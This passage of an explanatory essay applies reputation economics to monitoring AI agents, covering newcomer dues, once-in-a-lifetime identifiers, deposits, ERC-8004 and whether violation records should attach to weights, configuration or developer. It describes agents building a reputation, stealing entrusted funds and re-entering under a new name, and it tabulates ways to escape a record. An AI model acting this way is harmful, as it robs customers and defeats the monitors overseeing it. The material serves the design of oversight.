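In their model, players meet a random partner in each period. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the partner loses 1. A fixed share of players leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting for one period against anyone who has just cheated. If names are free, a player who cheats gets 2 instead of 1 and comes back as a newcomer.

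If all players defected whenever anyone cheated, a single accident or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. The workable solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect and keep the gain. Established players have to defect often enough that nobody wants to become a newcomer again.

Suppose 10% of players leave each period and mistakes are rare. A cheat who returns under a new name loses 2 points whenever an established player defects, and also gives up the chance to exploit other newcomers. These losses cancel the gain from cheating if established players defect against newcomers 58% of the time. The players then get about 95% of the payoff from full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Most newcomers have done nothing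 wrong, but treating them all well would make cheating profitable.

Newcomers can also be worse on average. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics*, model a market in which firms that have done badly leave and some re-enter as new firms. In the long run, entrants have the lowest reputation of any active firm.

For a monitor, the calculation is the same as for retraining. If one new agent in ten is an agent with one flag under a new name, the chance that a newcomer is unreliable rises from 2% to 5.4%, and the monitor should review the newcomer's work. Even one in 60 justifies review. In the dues model, giving newcomers only low-stakes work wastes more than letting established players profit from them. But the model assumes all players are alike, so it leaves out what a monitor could learn from a trial.

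Entry fees could replace the dues, but a fee large enough to deter rich players may keep out poor ones who would have behaved well. A deposit that cheaters forfeit avoids some of this problem but requires an authority to decide who cheated.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single identifier per community, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity, then signs the new pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic blind signature. The holder stays anonymous but can't get a second identifier, and other members can distrust anyone who doesn't have one. This works because the intermediary can tell whether a person has already received an identifier. But a developer can create any number of agents, so giving each agent an identifier would restrain nobody unless the identifier were also tied to something harder to replace,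 such as a registered company.

### When a good reputation makes betrayal more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows why a better reputation may not make an AI agent behave better when it handles other people's money. The models so far suggest that it would, because a party with a better reputation has more to lose. But a good reputation also brings the agent more business, and with it more money to steal. The agent, or whoever controls it, can build up a reputation, take what customers have entrusted to it, and start again under a new identity. The theory applies even if the AI system doesn't care about its future, because the owner's interest in profit is enough.

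In the model, an honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of business, while a dishonest one takes a share *θ* of it once. The agent gives the next period a weight of *β* relative to the current one. When reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, temptation grows with reputation if:

*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on that unit of business forever. With a fee of 6% and a *β* of 0.9, this value is 60% of the business. If the agent can steal 70%, each improvement in its reputation adds more to the gain from theft than to the value of honesty. With a *β* of 0.95, the fees are worth 120% of the business, and a better reputation makes the agent more trustworthy.

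Theft may still be unprofitable as the temptation grows, because the agent also has to re-enter the market and rebuild its business. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals makes theft even less attractive. The table applies the paper's formulas with a *β* of 0.9. Re-entry costs 5% of the largest possible volume of business, a new identity starts with 1% of that volume, and locking up a deposit costs 3% of its value per period.

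| Deposit as a share of the business handled | Effect of a better reputation on temptation | Theft pays once business exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Increases it | 45% of the maximum |
| 5% | Increases it | 69% of the maximum |
| 10% | Increases it | Never |
| 20% | Reduces it | Never |

A deposit of about 8% is therefore enough to prevent theft in this example, although below about 14% the temptation to steal still grows with reputation. A monitor that relied on reputation alone would be safest with agents of moderate reputation and would lose the most to those with the highest reputations.

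Gatta and colleagues find that when the required deposit rises, honest agents put no more effort into quality, and may put in less, because each unit of business becomes less profitable. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase some agents' temptation to steal, though under the paper's assumptions it never makes theft profitable where it wasn't before. They recommend setting the deposit no higher than deterrence requires.

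An agent has more reason to steal if it can keep its name and much of its reputation afterward than if it must start again with nothing. Simulations generally confirmed this. By the same logic, an agent would have even less reason to steal if it couldn't abandon its name and the theft left it with a worse record than a newcomer's.

The condition is only a guide to which markets are risky, because the paper has no data on real agents. In its simulations, the simple pattern did not hold in parts of the range once reputations changed faster. Some gains that a coding agent gets from misconduct, such as a higher training score, also don't grow with its reputation.

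### What a record should attach to

An AI agent can keep the same identifier after the model behind it changes. Gatta and colleagues discuss ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for AI agents that do business through the Ethereum blockchain. It gives each agent a token that records the address controlling it, what the agent can do and where to reach it. Customers can attach public feedback to this identity. Gatta and colleagues distinguish such a *protocol identity* from an *economic identity*, which would lead to someone who bears the consequences, and they note that the standard provides only a protocol identity on the blockchain. An owner could abandon a token with bad feedback, or keep one with good feedback and put a different model behind it.

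ERC-8004 has a separate registry for evidence such as cryptographic proofs and hardware-backed attestations about how an agent runs. Such attestations could help a monitor confirm that the agent now doing the work is the one with the good record.

A record of violations could be attached to the model's weights, to the deployed configuration (the weights with their instructions, tools and permissions), or to the developer. Which of these is suitable depends on what caused the violations.

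| Record attached to | Causes it tracks best | What makes it out of date | How someone could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Dispositions from training | Retraining | Retrain slightly and release under a new name |
| Configuration | Ambiguous instructions, unsafe permissions | Any change to instructions or tools | Change a minor setting |
| Developer | Poor training methods or testing | New methods, staff or owners | Set up a new company |

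The updating rule shows how much evidence to carry over when only one part changes. Suppose that if the coding agent is unreliable, there is a 70% chance that the cause is in its weights and a 30% chance that it is in its instructions. Rewriting the instructions then has a *ρ* of 30% and lowers the chance that the agent is unreliable from 36% to 26%. Replacing the weights has a *ρ* of 70% and lowers it to 12%. Neither change lowers the risk enough to justify using the agent without review. Treating every new configuration as a new agent would discard most of the evidence, and permanently flagging the weights would keep counting violations against a model even if a since-corrected instruction caused them.

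The developer's record affects the prior. Suppose one developer in nine is careless, and that 10% of careless developers' models are unreliable, compared with 1% of careful developers' models. The overall average is then the usual 2%. If one of a developer's models proves unreliable, the chance that the developer is careless rises from 11% to 56%, and the chance that its next model is unreliable rises from 2% to 6%.

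Monday's flag is weaker evidence, since the old model is still more likely to be reliable than not. Even so, the chance that the developer's next model is unreliable rises to 3.4%, and the expected violation rate rises to 1.5%. The monitor should therefore review even a model that the developer trained from scratch, at least until it has passed two reviews. Under these assumptions, certainty that the old disposition was gone would not justify skipping these reviews, because the developer might still be using the process that produced it.

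A monitor can store each flag with the version of the weights, the configuration and the developer's name, then decide how widely the flag applies once the cause is clearer. Deposits and penalties need a narrower target, often the developer. If a business downloads a model, retrains it and gives it new permissions, the target may be that business instead.
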